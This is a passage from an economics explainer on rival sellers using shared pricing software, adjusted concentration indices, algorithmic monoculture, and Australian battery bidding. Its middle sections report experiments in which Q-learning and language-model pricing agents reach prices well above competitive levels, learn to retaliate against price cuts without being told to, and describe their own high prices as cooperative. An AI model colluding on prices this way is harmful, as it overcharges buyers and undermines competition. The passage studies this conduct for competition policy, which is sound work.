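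$$\text{adjusted HHI} = \text{HHI}_{\text{owner}} + w\,(\text{HHI}_{\text{provider}} - \text{HHI}_{\text{owner}})$$

In the ten-seller market, the gap between the provider-level and seller-level HHI is 3,600, so a weight of 0.5 gives an adjusted HHI of 1,000 + 0.5 × 3,600 = 2,800. If the elasticity of demand is 2, the average markup is 14 percent, compared with 5 percent at a weight of zero. The adjusted HHI passes 1,800 once the weight exceeds about 0.22. If the tenth seller switches from its own software to A's, the provider-level HHI rises by 2 × 60 × 10 = 1,200, and the adjusted HHI rises by 600 at a weight of 0.5, even though no firm has acquired another.

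A software provider could apply such a weight more directly than a common shareholder can. A fund has to influence managers, who may ignore it, whereas the provider's code sets the price. The provider's motive is less obvious, since it normally earns fees rather than its clients' profits, but it may be able to charge more for software that keeps prices high. Eschenbaum connects the weight in the electricity study to the common-ownership literature and estimates it at close to 1 for batteries, but only where one provider runs more than roughly 30 percent of the battery capacity that is close to setting the price. If that pattern is general, $w$ depends on concentration, so an authority can't pick one value and apply it everywhere.

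### Reasons to distrust the adjusted figure

The derivation assumes, as Cournot did, that firms choose quantities of an identical product, but pricing software sets prices, often for products that differ. Backus and colleagues warn that the modified HHI need not have any relationship to prices when Cournot's assumptions don't hold.

They also give the corresponding formula for price competition between differentiated products, in which a seller treats part of its rival's margin as an extra cost of winning a customer. The size of that part depends on the diversion ratio, the fraction of the customers the seller loses who go to that rival. For example, a hotel with a cost of $80 per room and an own-price elasticity of 5 charges $100 when it ignores its rivals. Suppose another hotel uses the same software and earns a margin of $20. With a conduct weight of 0.5 and a diversion ratio of 30 percent,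 the extra cost is 0.5 × 0.3 × 20 = $3, and the first hotel's price becomes 83 × 1.25, or $103.75, if the other hotel's price doesn't change. With a diversion ratio of 3 percent, the price is about $100.40. The two hotels' market shares could be the same in both cases, so the adjusted HHI wouldn't distinguish the cases.

Market shares also respond to conduct. Suppose the ten sellers all have the same costs, the elasticity stays at 2 and the weight rises from 0 to 0.5. A's users cut their output most, because each has five fellow users to protect. In the new equilibrium, each of A's users holds 6.8 percent of the market, each of B's users 11.9 percent and the independent seller 23.7 percent. The markup rises from 5 to 11.9 percent and the price by about 8 percent. (The 14 percent markup given above assumes that shares stay equal at a weight of 0.5, which happens only if A's users have lower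 costs than the rest.) The provider-level HHI falls from 4,600 to about 3,480, so an authority tracking it could easily conclude, wrongly, that competition had increased.

Economists have been debating a similar problem in the airline industry. *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2017) calculated the modified HHI for American air routes. Common ownership added more than ten times the increase that the 2010 merger guidelines treated as likely to enhance market power, and fares were about 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been under separate ownership. To better isolate the causal effect, the paper also used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival investment manager, which changed the ownership of airlines for reasons that probably had little to do with fares. That method gave a larger estimate of 10 to 12 percent.

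Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, computed the index once with real market shares and invented ownership, and once with real ownership and invented shares. Fares were correlated with the first version but showed no significant correlation with the second, which suggests that market shares produced the original result. Kennedy, O'Brien and colleagues (2017), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, replaced the index with the weights themselves and found no evidence that common ownership raised fares. The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, paid for that work, though its criticism of the index does not depend on who funded it. O'Brien is one of the economists who developed the index.

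The dispute isn't over, but both sides' work supports the rule that a regression of prices on the provider-level HHI should not be treated as measuring the effect of shared algorithms. Backus and colleagues recommend testing the weights that firms put on one another's profits, which are harder to estimate. Authorities have also been cautious. AlixPartners (2019) reports that the European Commission considered the modified HHI in one decision but said it did not ultimately rely on the measure.

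The adjusted HHI is still useful because it shows which assumption separates 1,000 from 4,600, and a wide gap gives an authority a reason to investigate. But as a finding about prices, 2,800 is no more reliable than the 0.5 used to calculate it.

### Harm without any conduct weight

Shared software can hurt buyers even if every seller cares only about its own profit. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) models two sellers that each decide whether to offer a customer a discount. Each uses an algorithm to predict whether the customer would pay full price.

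Suppose each algorithm correctly predicts whether a customer needs a discount 80 percent of the time. If the algorithms err independently, both sellers wrongly refuse the discount to a customer who can't afford the full price 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both use the same algorithm, this happens 20 percent of the time. A shared algorithm also hurts customers who would pay full price, because the chance that at least one seller mistakenly offers them the discount falls from 36 percent to 20 percent. Jo and colleagues prove that consumers become worse off as the errors become more correlated, as long as both sellers follow their algorithms. Sellers may prefer a less accurate algorithm because it matches their rival's, particularly when customers are sensitive to price. The adjusted HHI would not reflect any of these effects if $w$ were zero.

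Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for heavy reliance on the same algorithm. In 2021, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that two employers can each have an incentive to adopt the same, more accurate hiring algorithm, yet both end up worse off than if they had kept using their own less accurate judgement.

Raghavan has since become a sceptic. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the most common complaint, that a shared algorithm locks some people out everywhere. With 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job however employers choose, and a runner-up at one firm gets hired by the next. They take the loss of information more seriously, because several independent judgements are usually better than one. Even so, a single system that combines many different algorithms could do as well as separate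 ones, if anyone can build it. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that, in a generalised version of the hiring model, employers who freely choose their source of advice achieve at least half the total value of the best possible arrangement. This worst-case guarantee still allows a large loss, of up to half the value.

These replies are persuasive about hiring but much less so about prices. The argument about lockouts assumes a fixed number of jobs, but the number of discounts isn't fixed. In the example above, the share of poorer customers who go without rises from 4 to 20 percent. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm shuts more people out if every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold. They think this rule describes hiring poorly, but it describes fairly well how a seller decides who gets a discount. The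 employers in these models also don't compete on wages, so the models leave out the kind of competition that matters most to a competition authority.

### When a shared model leads to shared decisions

Whether sellers on the same model behave alike is an empirical question. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet against one another on the answers to factual questions. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and raising the number to 40 made almost no difference. The market was no more accurate than one copy working alone.

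Their formula for the effective number of forecasters, where $\rho$ is the correlation of errors, is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Dividing 10,000 by the adjusted HHI of $N$ equal sellers with one provider gives the same expression, with $w$ in place of $\rho$, but the two variables measure different things. Two agents can make all the same mistakes and still compete fiercely, in which case $\rho$ is 1 and $w$ is 0. Evidence that models make similar errors therefore can't be used as a conduct weight.

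Copies also seem unusually good at making the same choice when they have a reason to. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave people and 16 language models tasks such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. When matching answers were rewarded, copies of one model agreed 72 percent of the time and people 31 percent. When *different* answers were rewarded, copies still agreed 27 percent of the time and people only 4 percent. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy changed its written reasoning but had little effect on the results. Naming a city is very different from setting a price, but sellers in tacit collusion also have to settle on a common choice without talking. The results therefore give some reason to think that copies of one model would find this easier than people do.

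Using models from different companies helps, but how much is unclear. In Begin and colleagues' tests, the correlation fell from 0.68 between copies of one model to 0.40 between different models, but at 0.40 ten agents are still equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Those numbers probably overstate the problem, because any forecasters will err in the same direction when an event surprises everyone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this by comparing which wrong answers models choose. On one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more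 accurate models, even from different companies. If that continues as models improve, counting by provider or by model will miss a growing part of the similarity. Similarity across companies would also fit the freight simulation by Ezaki and colleagues, where mixing three companies' models made little difference.

Owners can make copies of the same model behave less alike by giving them different instructions. When Begin and colleagues assigned copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Ballestero and colleagues reduced agreement by giving models different personas or by raising the temperature, which makes output more random. When copies were rewarded for differing, neither change reduced their agreement to the human level.

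Sellers' power to reject an algorithm's price may matter more than whether they share a provider. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants acting as sellers could adopt a pricing algorithm that starts at the collusive price. When both sellers in a market adopted it, they charged the monopoly price of 4 throughout if the algorithm set the price, but averaged about 2.5 if it only recommended one. The sellers had the same software in both versions, and a provider-level HHI would have been 10,000 in both.

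Some settings, however, make prices differ without making them independent. In Eschenbaum's model of battery bidding, one part of each bid reflects the battery's own situation and another follows the provider's forecast of scarcity. Owners' settings can change the first part a great deal, but every client's bid still rises when the forecast does. Similarly, a shop that adds 5 percent to A's recommended price will charge more than a neighbour that follows the recommendation exactly, but their prices will rise and fall together. By contrast, a shop that tells the software to clear its stock by Friday has given it a different aim, and its price may well move in the opposite direction.

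Sales figures don't reveal any of this. Begin and colleagues suggest that trading platforms monitor the effective number of forecasters and consider having participants disclose which model their agents use. In a pricing market, an authority would also need to know how often sellers override the software. It could then run each seller's deployment, with its real instructions and settings, on the same test data and check which sellers' prices move together.

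## Do AI pricing agents collude in experiments, and would concentration figures predict it?

AI pricing agents often reach prices well above the competitive level in simulated markets with a few sellers, without anyone telling them to. Researchers can measure the gap because they write the demand function themselves and so know the competitive price. Concentration figures predict these high prices only loosely, because prices depend heavily on which model sets them and what information it receives.

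### The standard experiment

Most studies use the same simulated market. In each period, all sellers set their prices at once, without communicating. Customers then choose one of the sellers or buy nothing, according to a formula called logit demand:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{(a-p_j)/\mu} + 1}$$

Here $q_i$ is the share of potential customers who buy from seller $i$, $p_i$ is its price, $a$ is the quality of the products and $n$ is the number of sellers. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. A large $\mu$ means that customers see the products as quite different, so few switch to a cheaper rival. Researchers usually set $a$ to 2 and $\mu$ to 0.25.

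If each unit costs $1 to supply and there are four sellers, the competitive price is $1.33. At that price, no seller can raise its profit for the period by changing its own price alone. A monopolist that owned all four products would charge $2.05. At that price, 24 percent of potential customers would buy nothing, compared with 2 percent at the competitive price. Each seller earns about 8 cents per potential customer at the competitive price and 20 cents at the monopoly price.

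The collusion index places the sellers' average profit $\bar{\pi}$ between the competitive profit $\pi^N$ and the monopoly profit $\pi^M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

With four sellers, an average profit of 14 cents is about halfway between the two and gives an index of about 0.5.

### Algorithms that learn to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built this market for a simple kind of AI called Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price it could charge now, given each combination of prices the sellers might have charged last period. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, then updates that estimate using the profit it earns. Sometimes it picks a random price to test it, but it does this less often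 as time passes.

With two sellers and 15 possible prices, each table has 3,375 entries. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, stopping each one when neither program had changed its preferred prices for 100,000 periods. The average collusion index was 85 percent.

To find out why neither program cut its price, the researchers forced one to do so for a single period. The other program then cut its price too. If both had been charging $1.78, for example, the second program dropped to about $1.54, whatever the size of the first cut. Both then raised their prices back towards the old level, usually within five to seven periods. The program that cut first ended up worse off in more than 95 percent of cases. Nobody had programmed this punishment, and the two programs could communicate only through their prices.

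Programs that couldn't use such threats priced close to the competitive level. When Calvano and colleagues made the programs give much less weight to future profit, the index fell to 16 percent. It was also low when the programs had no memory of past prices and therefore couldn't detect undercutting.

### Language models need no training

A firm is unlikely to let pricing software learn by setting bad prices for hundreds of thousands of periods. Language models avoid this problem because their developers have already trained them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same market for 300 periods. Each agent received up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous period. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. It wasn't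 told the demand formula or that its rival was also software.

The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, which differed by a few sentences, in 21 runs each. The first repeated that the agent should maximise profit. The second encouraged it to try risky or aggressive prices, and pointed out that a seller who undercuts its competitor will usually sell more. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but much higher with the first, which brought total profit close to the monopoly level. Agents given the first version already knew that undercutting raises sales, and said so when asked. The owner-level HHI was about 5,000 and the provider-level HHI 10,000 with both versions.

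The agents seem to set high prices partly to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to earlier points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had originally. Agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices for several periods, much as the Q-learning programs did. Fish and colleagues report in the 2026 version of the paper that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2 and for markets that mix different agents.

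### More sellers, lower prices, similar overcharge

If concentration figures predict collusion, it should weaken as the number of sellers rises. It did in the Q-learning experiment, where the index fell from 85 percent with two sellers to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. Part of the decline may come from worse learning, because with four sellers each program's table has more than 750,000 entries and the same amount of random experimentation covers less of it. When the programs experimented more, the index reached nearly 75 percent with three sellers.

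The fall in the index also makes the gain to buyers look larger than it is. Extra sellers lower the competitive price, and the index measures profit against that lower benchmark. If all sellers in a market charge the same price, we can use the demand formula to convert each index value into a price. An index of 85 percent with two sellers means a price of about $1.77, and 56 percent with four means about $1.63. Customers save 14 cents, but the competitive price falls by the same amount, from $1.47 to $1.33, so prices are about a fifth above the competitive level in both cases.

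Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested markets with two to five sellers, running each market size ten times with a freely available language model from DeepSeek. They conclude that additional sellers break up collusion, but they measure every price against $1.47, the competitive price with two sellers, which understates the overcharge in larger markets. The table uses the competitive price for each number of sellers, so its percentages differ from the published ones.

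| Equal sellers | HHI | Competitive price | Q-learning: price above competitive | Language model: average price | Language model: price above competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | $1.47 | 20% | $1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | 3,333 | $1.37 | 21% | $2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 2,500 | $1.33 | 22% | $1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | 2,000 | $1.31 | not tested | $1.51 | 15% |

Three language-model sellers charged exactly $2.00, the monopoly price for three sellers. Because that is a round number, it's hard to tell whether they found the most profitable price or just picked a round one. Five sellers never settled on a common price within 1,000 periods, so Keppo and colleagues count them as failing to collude. Even so, their final prices were at least 15 percent above the competitive price, since the lowest of the five averaged $1.51 across runs.

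Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found even less of a pattern in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. The competitive price was at most 0.113 and the highest allowed price was 0.36. Three identical agents averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods, while four charged 0.36 and split the profit equally. Each result comes from a single run, so the results show that a market with more sellers can end up with higher prices, but not how often this happens.

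All the markets in the table have an HHI above the American threshold of 1,800. A market with equal sellers needs at least six of them to fall below it. The results are therefore little help in judging whether the threshold is in the right place, since none of these studies tested a market below it.

### Eleven markets with the same number of sellers

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, kept the number of sellers at four and varied the models that set their prices. The agents used the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Of the 11 combinations tested, four used one model for all sellers, six split the sellers evenly between two models, and one gave every seller a different model. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods and measured the last 50 periods of each run. Lee counted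 a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50.

Every market had four equal sellers, so the owner-level HHI was always 2,500. But the collusion index ranged from −0.15 to 0.92. The price index in the table is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Models | Provider-level HHI | Collusion index | Average price | Price index | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
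| Gemini only | 10,000 | 0.72 | $2.29 | 1.33 | 19 |
| Claude only | 10,000 | 0.79 | $1.91 | 0.80 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 10,000 | 0.24 | $1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| GPT only | 10,000 | −0.15 | $2.62 | 1.78 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 5,000 | 0.92 | $2.08 | 1.03 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 5,000 | 0.73 | $1.82 | 0.68 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 5,000 | 0.33 | $1.56 | 0.32 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 5,000 | 0.35 | $2.06 | 1.01 | 1 |
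| Claude and GPT | 5,000 | −0.04 | $1.55 | 0.30 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 5,000 | −0.11 | $1.55 | 0.30 | 2 |
| All four | 2,500 | 0.02 | $1.41 | 0.11 | 5 |

The GPT market has the highest price but a negative collusion index, because the index measures profit, and profit falls when prices rise above the monopoly level as well as when they drop below the competitive one. In 14 of the 20 GPT runs, prices drifted to between about $2.80 and $3.20. At $3.00, about 93 percent of potential customers buy nothing, each seller earns 3.4 cents and the index is −0.40. The index is the same at $1.14, where nearly everyone buys, so an authority that looked only at profits would mistake the GPT market for a fiercely competitive one.

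The provider-level HHI tracks prices better than the owner-level HHI, which is the same for all these markets. Lee doesn't group the results by provider-level HHI, but averaging the table's rows at each level gives a price index of 1.04 at 10,000, 0.61 at 5,000 and 0.11 at 2,500. Each model supplies a quarter of the sellers in all three groups, so the decline isn't due to one group having more sellers whose model sets high prices.

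That decline is weak evidence. Price indices vary widely among markets with the same provider-level HHI, from 0.24 to 1.78 in the first group and from 0.30 to 1.03 in the second, and the last group contains only one composition. Much of the drop between the first two groups comes from GPT's drifting prices. Without the markets that include GPT, the average price index falls only from 0.79 to 0.68, and the average collusion index for those same markets rises from 0.58 to 0.66. Lee found an average collusion index of 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across all uniform ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average uniform market.

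Switching some sellers to another provider can also increase collusion. If two of four sellers using DeepSeek switch to Gemini, the provider-level HHI falls from 10,000 to 5,000, but the average price rises from $1.51 to $1.82 and the collusion index triples.

### One model can set the price for everyone

Gemini has this effect because of its opening price and when it stops changing its price. In the first period, every Gemini agent in every run charged $3.00, and every Claude agent charged $2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which Gemini and Claude agents rarely changed theirs. Markets that included Gemini therefore started at higher prices and usually settled at higher prices too. DeepSeek agents undercut more readily, which lowered Claude's prices before they settled but had less effect on Gemini's.

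GPT agents instead made prices less stable. Prices settled in 102 of the 120 runs without a GPT agent, compared with 11 of the 100 runs that had one. Two GPT agents among four were enough to keep prices from settling in nearly every market.

The agents that kept prices up gained less from it than their rivals did. In the market shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged $1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers $1.79. At those prices, the demand formula gives the two DeepSeek sellers together 56 percent of sales and the two Gemini sellers 44 percent. The owner-level HHI is about 2,540, close to the 2,500 it would be if all four sellers had equal shares. An authority looking for the dominant AI system would naturally start with the one that has the larger share, so it would wrongly pick DeepSeek when Gemini was keeping prices up.

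These results give another reason not to apply one conduct weight everywhere. When all sellers charge the same price, a weight of $w$ on every rival's profit gives

$$p = c + \frac{\mu}{1 - q - w(n-1)q}$$

where $c$ is the cost per unit and $q$ is each seller's share of potential customers. Setting $w$ to 0 gives the competitive price and setting it to 1 gives the monopoly price. Claude's average price corresponds to a weight of about 0.8, and DeepSeek's to about 0.37. The market with all four models comes out at 0.2, even though no two of its sellers share a provider. These weights only describe the level of prices, and DeepSeek's averages over very different runs, half of which ended near the competitive price.

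Lee expects the models' ranking to change as companies release new ones. Lee also tested the cheapest versions available, and stronger models may price differently. The study did not include uneven mixtures, such as three sellers using one model and one using another, which would have a provider-level HHI of 6,250. Such markets may be common if one provider leads.

### Patience and information

Keppo and colleagues looked for differences between sellers that do break up collusion. Their model extends the earlier condition on $\delta$, the value today of a dollar next period, to price cuts that may go unnoticed. If undercutting gains a seller $G$ for one period, and costs it $L$ in every later period if its rival notices, which happens with probability $\rho$, then undercutting doesn't pay if

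$$\delta \geq \frac{G}{G + \rho L}$$

In the two-seller market at the monopoly price, a seller that makes the best undercut gains about 7.4 cents per potential customer, then loses about 11.5 cents per period once the rival responds. To deter the undercut, the discount factor $\delta$ must be at least 0.39 if the rival always notices and 0.56 if it notices half the time.

The condition must hold for both sellers, so one impatient seller should undermine collusion. Two patient agents, told to use a $\delta$ of 0.95, charged 22 percent more than the competitive price. Replacing one with an agent that cared only about the current period cut the excess to 10 percent. Two impatient agents charged the competitive price.

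Access to price data mattered even more. When one of two patient agents couldn't see its rival's past prices, the overcharge fell to 7 percent. The formula predicts the direction of this change but not its size, because at a $\delta$ of 0.95 even a 4 percent chance of detection should deter undercutting. The agents' written explanations suggest a simpler reason for the drop. The agent without the data held its price at $1.60 and ignored its rival's attempts to go higher, so the rival settled just below $1.60.

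When Keppo and colleagues repeated the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, both differences between agents again lowered prices, but prices stayed much higher than with DeepSeek. The overcharge fell from 57 percent for two patient agents to 36 percent with one impatient agent and 42 percent with unequal information. Even GPT-5-mini agents that differed from each other charged more than matching DeepSeek agents.

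Differences between the models themselves had mixed effects on prices. A language model and a Q-learning program never settled on a common price, and their prices ended only 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level. But a large and a small version of the same DeepSeek model charged 21 percent more than the competitive price, almost as much as two large ones, though they took more than twice as long to reach that level. Together with Lee's results, this suggests that mixing language models from different companies protects against collusion much less reliably than mixing different *kinds* of algorithm, but a provider-level HHI does not distinguish between the two.

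The same model can behave in opposite ways depending on how a firm sets it up. Bichler and colleagues compared two deployments in the market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. In the first, agents set a price every period after reading a full record that included their rival's prices. In the second, agents saw only summaries of their own results and chose the odds of charging each possible price, updating them every 25 or 50 periods. Customers kept 15 percent of the total gains from trade when agents of the first kind competed with each other, and 95 percent when agents of the second kind did.

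To find out which difference mattered, the researchers changed one feature at a time in the logit market. Letting agents choose odds instead of a single price left prices at about the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices or replacing the full record with a summary roughly halved the price index. The full second deployment lowered it to 0.13. Each version had only five runs, and results varied widely between runs, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. But if two sellers use the same model, provider-level HHI is the same with either deployment.

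Hiding prices doesn't always help, though. When Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that had full information with one that couldn't see its rival's prices, the second agent learned from its own sales that high prices were safe. In the one run they report, the winning price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods, more than twice the competitive level.

### Are the high prices just a failure to explore?

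These high prices may not be the result of collusion. Lee notes that Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer and colleagues (2022) argued that insufficient exploration can produce results that look collusive. A program that stops experimenting too early may never discover that a lower price would earn it more. Its high price would then be a mistake, unsupported by any threat to retaliate if rivals cut theirs.

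Wu and Zeevi (2026) express the argument mathematically in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*. In their model, sellers estimate demand from noisy sales data, charge the price that looks best, and add small random changes to keep learning. If sellers ignore one another's prices and the random changes shrink over time, prices can settle almost anywhere between competitive and collusive levels, depending on chance. If the changes continue, prices become competitive. Sellers that account for rivals' prices learn the true demand and earn more, so every seller has a reason to switch to that method, which also leads to competitive prices.

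The argument is strong against some of the results. In four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, all four agents stayed at the $3.00 they had charged in the first period. Under the demand formula, any one of them could have raised its profit about sixteenfold by cutting its price to $1.80. Yet the agents wrote in their notes that they were in a stable cooperative equilibrium that nobody had a reason to leave. Gemini and Claude agents also showed little sign of punishing price cuts. After period 30, they responded to a new undercut with a cut of their own only about one time in five.

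Poor exploration explains the original Q-learning result much less well. Calvano and colleagues checked for this mistake and found that in about half of the sessions, neither program could have done better given how the other behaved. In the rest, the programs lost very little, and the average loss across all sessions was 0.2 percent. Prices were also close to competitive when the programs were short-sighted or had no memory, whereas poor exploration alone should have kept them high. Wu and Zeevi can't rule out this kind of punishment, because their sellers always choose the price that looks best for the current period, without considering how a rival might respond later.

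Whether GPT-4 pricing agents collude in the experiments by Fish and colleagues depends on the definition. The experiments show that concern about price wars raises prices and that agents react to price cuts, but not that each agent was doing the best it could against the other. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as any above-competitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without anyone designing them to. Calvano and colleagues use the word only for prices sustained by rewards and punishments.

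The distinction doesn't matter to someone buying the product today. A customer who pays $1.91 instead of $1.33 loses 58 cents either way. Keppo and colleagues make this argument in more general terms. In the Gemini-only market, customers were worse off on average than under a monopoly because of the four runs stuck at $3.00.

It does affect how long the high prices last. A firm whose agent drove away 93 percent of its potential customers would presumably notice and step in. A firm whose agent charged Claude's $1.91 would have much less reason to look, since profits were close to the monopoly level. A rival that experimented could still earn about 50 percent more by cutting to $1.55, at least until the others responded. But an undercutter doesn't guarantee competitive prices. DeepSeek agents persistently undercut Gemini by only a few cents, and the price stayed near $1.80.

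The cause also affects whether concentration figures help. Collusion that depends on threats should get harder as sellers are added, but agents that simply stop experimenting could do so in a market of four sellers or forty. An authority could tell the two apart with Calvano and colleagues' test, by running the sellers' actual agents in a simulation, forcing one to cut its price, and checking whether the others retaliate.

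## What happens in real markets when rivals use the same pricing software?

In at least two markets, Australian electricity and American apartments, rivals that share pricing software seem to compete less than they otherwise would. In Germany, margins rose at neighbouring petrol stations that all used pricing algorithms, though nobody knows whether they used the same one. Researchers don't know the competitive price in these markets, so they have to infer from sellers' behaviour whether the sellers are competing less.

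### How batteries sell electricity

The most detailed evidence comes from Eschenbaum's study of battery bidding in Australia's National Electricity Market from April 2025 to February 2026. The market runs regional auctions that clear every five minutes, and it publishes every bid. Batteries mostly charge around midday, when solar power makes electricity cheap, and sell in the evening, when demand is high and the sun has gone down.

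A battery's owner can offer its output in up to ten price bands. It might offer 30 megawatts (MW) at $50 per megawatt-hour (MWh), 40 MW at $150 and 30 MW at $400, all in Australian dollars. The market operator accepts the cheapest offers until supply meets demand, and pays every successful seller the price of the last offer it accepts. The owner must fix its prices by 12:30 pm the day before, but it can move quantities between bands until shortly before each auction clears. It can therefore hold output back simply by moving it into a band priced too high for the operator to accept.

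The operator doesn't record whose software makes these choices, so Eschenbaum inferred it from company filings, product pages, owners' statements and, in some cases, the hardware a battery uses. This linked 42 of the 52 batteries in the study to 11 providers, including some owners that use in-house systems. Tesla's Autobidder runs 14 of the batteries and Fluence's Mosaic runs 10. Together they account for about two thirds of the capacity with a known provider.

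| Region | Batteries | Providers | Largest provider | Provider-level HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 11 | 5 | Fluence, 63% | 4,620 |
| Queensland | 10 | 4 | Tesla, 59% | 4,180 |
| Victoria | 12 | 5 | Tesla, 57% | 4,140 |
| South Australia | 9 | 7 | AGL's in-house system, 29% | 2,010 |

All four figures exceed the American threshold of 1,800. But they cover only batteries, which compete with gas, hydro and other plants, so they don't measure concentration in the electricity market as a whole.

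Eschenbaum finds that providers are more than twice as concentrated as owners in Queensland and Victoria. The capacities and owners listed for Queensland give an owner-level HHI of about 1,860, compared with 4,180 by provider. But the Queensland government owns CS Energy, Stanwell and CleanCo, which together have about 46 percent of the capacity. Counting them as one owner raises the owner-level HHI to about 3,240, much closer to the provider-level figure.

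### Why bids move together

Batteries with the same provider tend to change their bids at the same moments. In July 2025, the operator began publishing how much energy each region's batteries held. Among batteries in the same region, the correlation in the timing of bid changes then rose from 0.22 to 0.35 for pairs that shared a provider and stayed at around 0.04 for pairs that didn't. Bids also moved together more in regions with a higher provider-level HHI, but four regions are too few to show that concentration was the cause.

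None of this proves collusion. If the software running two batteries forecasts a shortage at seven o'clock, both will save their charge for it, even if each owner cares only about its own profit. *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) shows that a shared provider may strengthen this effect without raising the average price.

The model has many sellers and many local markets, where demand is sometimes strong and sometimes weak. Only the provider can tell which markets are busy. Suppose each seller's sales are $a - 2p + P$, where $p$ is its own price, $P$ is its rivals' average price, and $a$ is 120 in a busy market and 60 in a quiet one. Busy and quiet markets are equally common, and units cost nothing to supply.

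| Who sets prices | Busy market | Quiet market | Seller's average profit | Average price paid per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers that can't tell the markets apart | $30 | $30 | $1,800 | $30.00 |
| Informed sellers, each acting alone | $40 | $20 | $2,000 | $33.33 |
| One provider, for every seller | $45 | $15 | $2,025 | $33.75 |

The average of the two prices is $30 in every row, but buyers pay more per unit as the gap between the prices grows, because they buy more in the busy market. Most of the sellers' extra profit comes from the information, and only $25 comes from having one provider design the prices.

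The provider doesn't add a general markup because it earns its money from subscription fees. A seller will pay no more than the software adds to its profit. If subscribers charged more everywhere, a seller that didn't subscribe would also benefit from their high prices, so the provider would have to lower its fee.

Subscribers also have a reason to ignore the recommendations. If everyone else charges $45 in the busy market, a seller earns the most by charging $41.25. In Harrington and Ortner's model, the provider prevents this by threatening to stop serving clients that don't comply. The provider can impose wider price swings when clients place more value on future service. A defendant in litigation over such software had retained Harrington, though nobody connected with the case funded the study.

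In *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal find that when an algorithm can also use information about rivals' demand, prices respond more strongly to changes in demand and move together more closely. Both effects are larger when one provider designs all the algorithms. Eschenbaum gets a similar result in a model of batteries. With fewer providers, the average price stays the same but prices follow scarcity more closely, so households pay the highest prices when they use the most. These effects can occur at a conduct weight of zero, so the adjusted HHI wouldn't capture them.

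Other models are less reassuring about the average price. *Third Party Pricing Algorithms and the Intensity of Competition* (Harrington, 2020) found an anticompetitive effect even when only one firm in a market uses the provider's algorithm, and a larger effect when more firms do. With a single user, the provider-level and owner-level HHIs are identical, so comparing them would not detect this effect.

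### Testing whether software protects rivals' profits

To separate shared information from reduced competition, Eschenbaum looked for evenings on which a battery passed up a profit that would have cost other clients of the same provider money. The test works as follows:

1. Find an interval between 4 pm and 10 pm in which a battery offered some output just above the clearing price.
2. Move part of that output down to the clearing price, and leave every other bid unchanged.
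3. Run the auction again, using software that typically reproduces the official price to within about 5 cents.
4. Calculate the change in the owner's profit, allowing for what the energy would have been worth later in the evening.
5. Calculate the change in profit at batteries that have the same provider but different owners.

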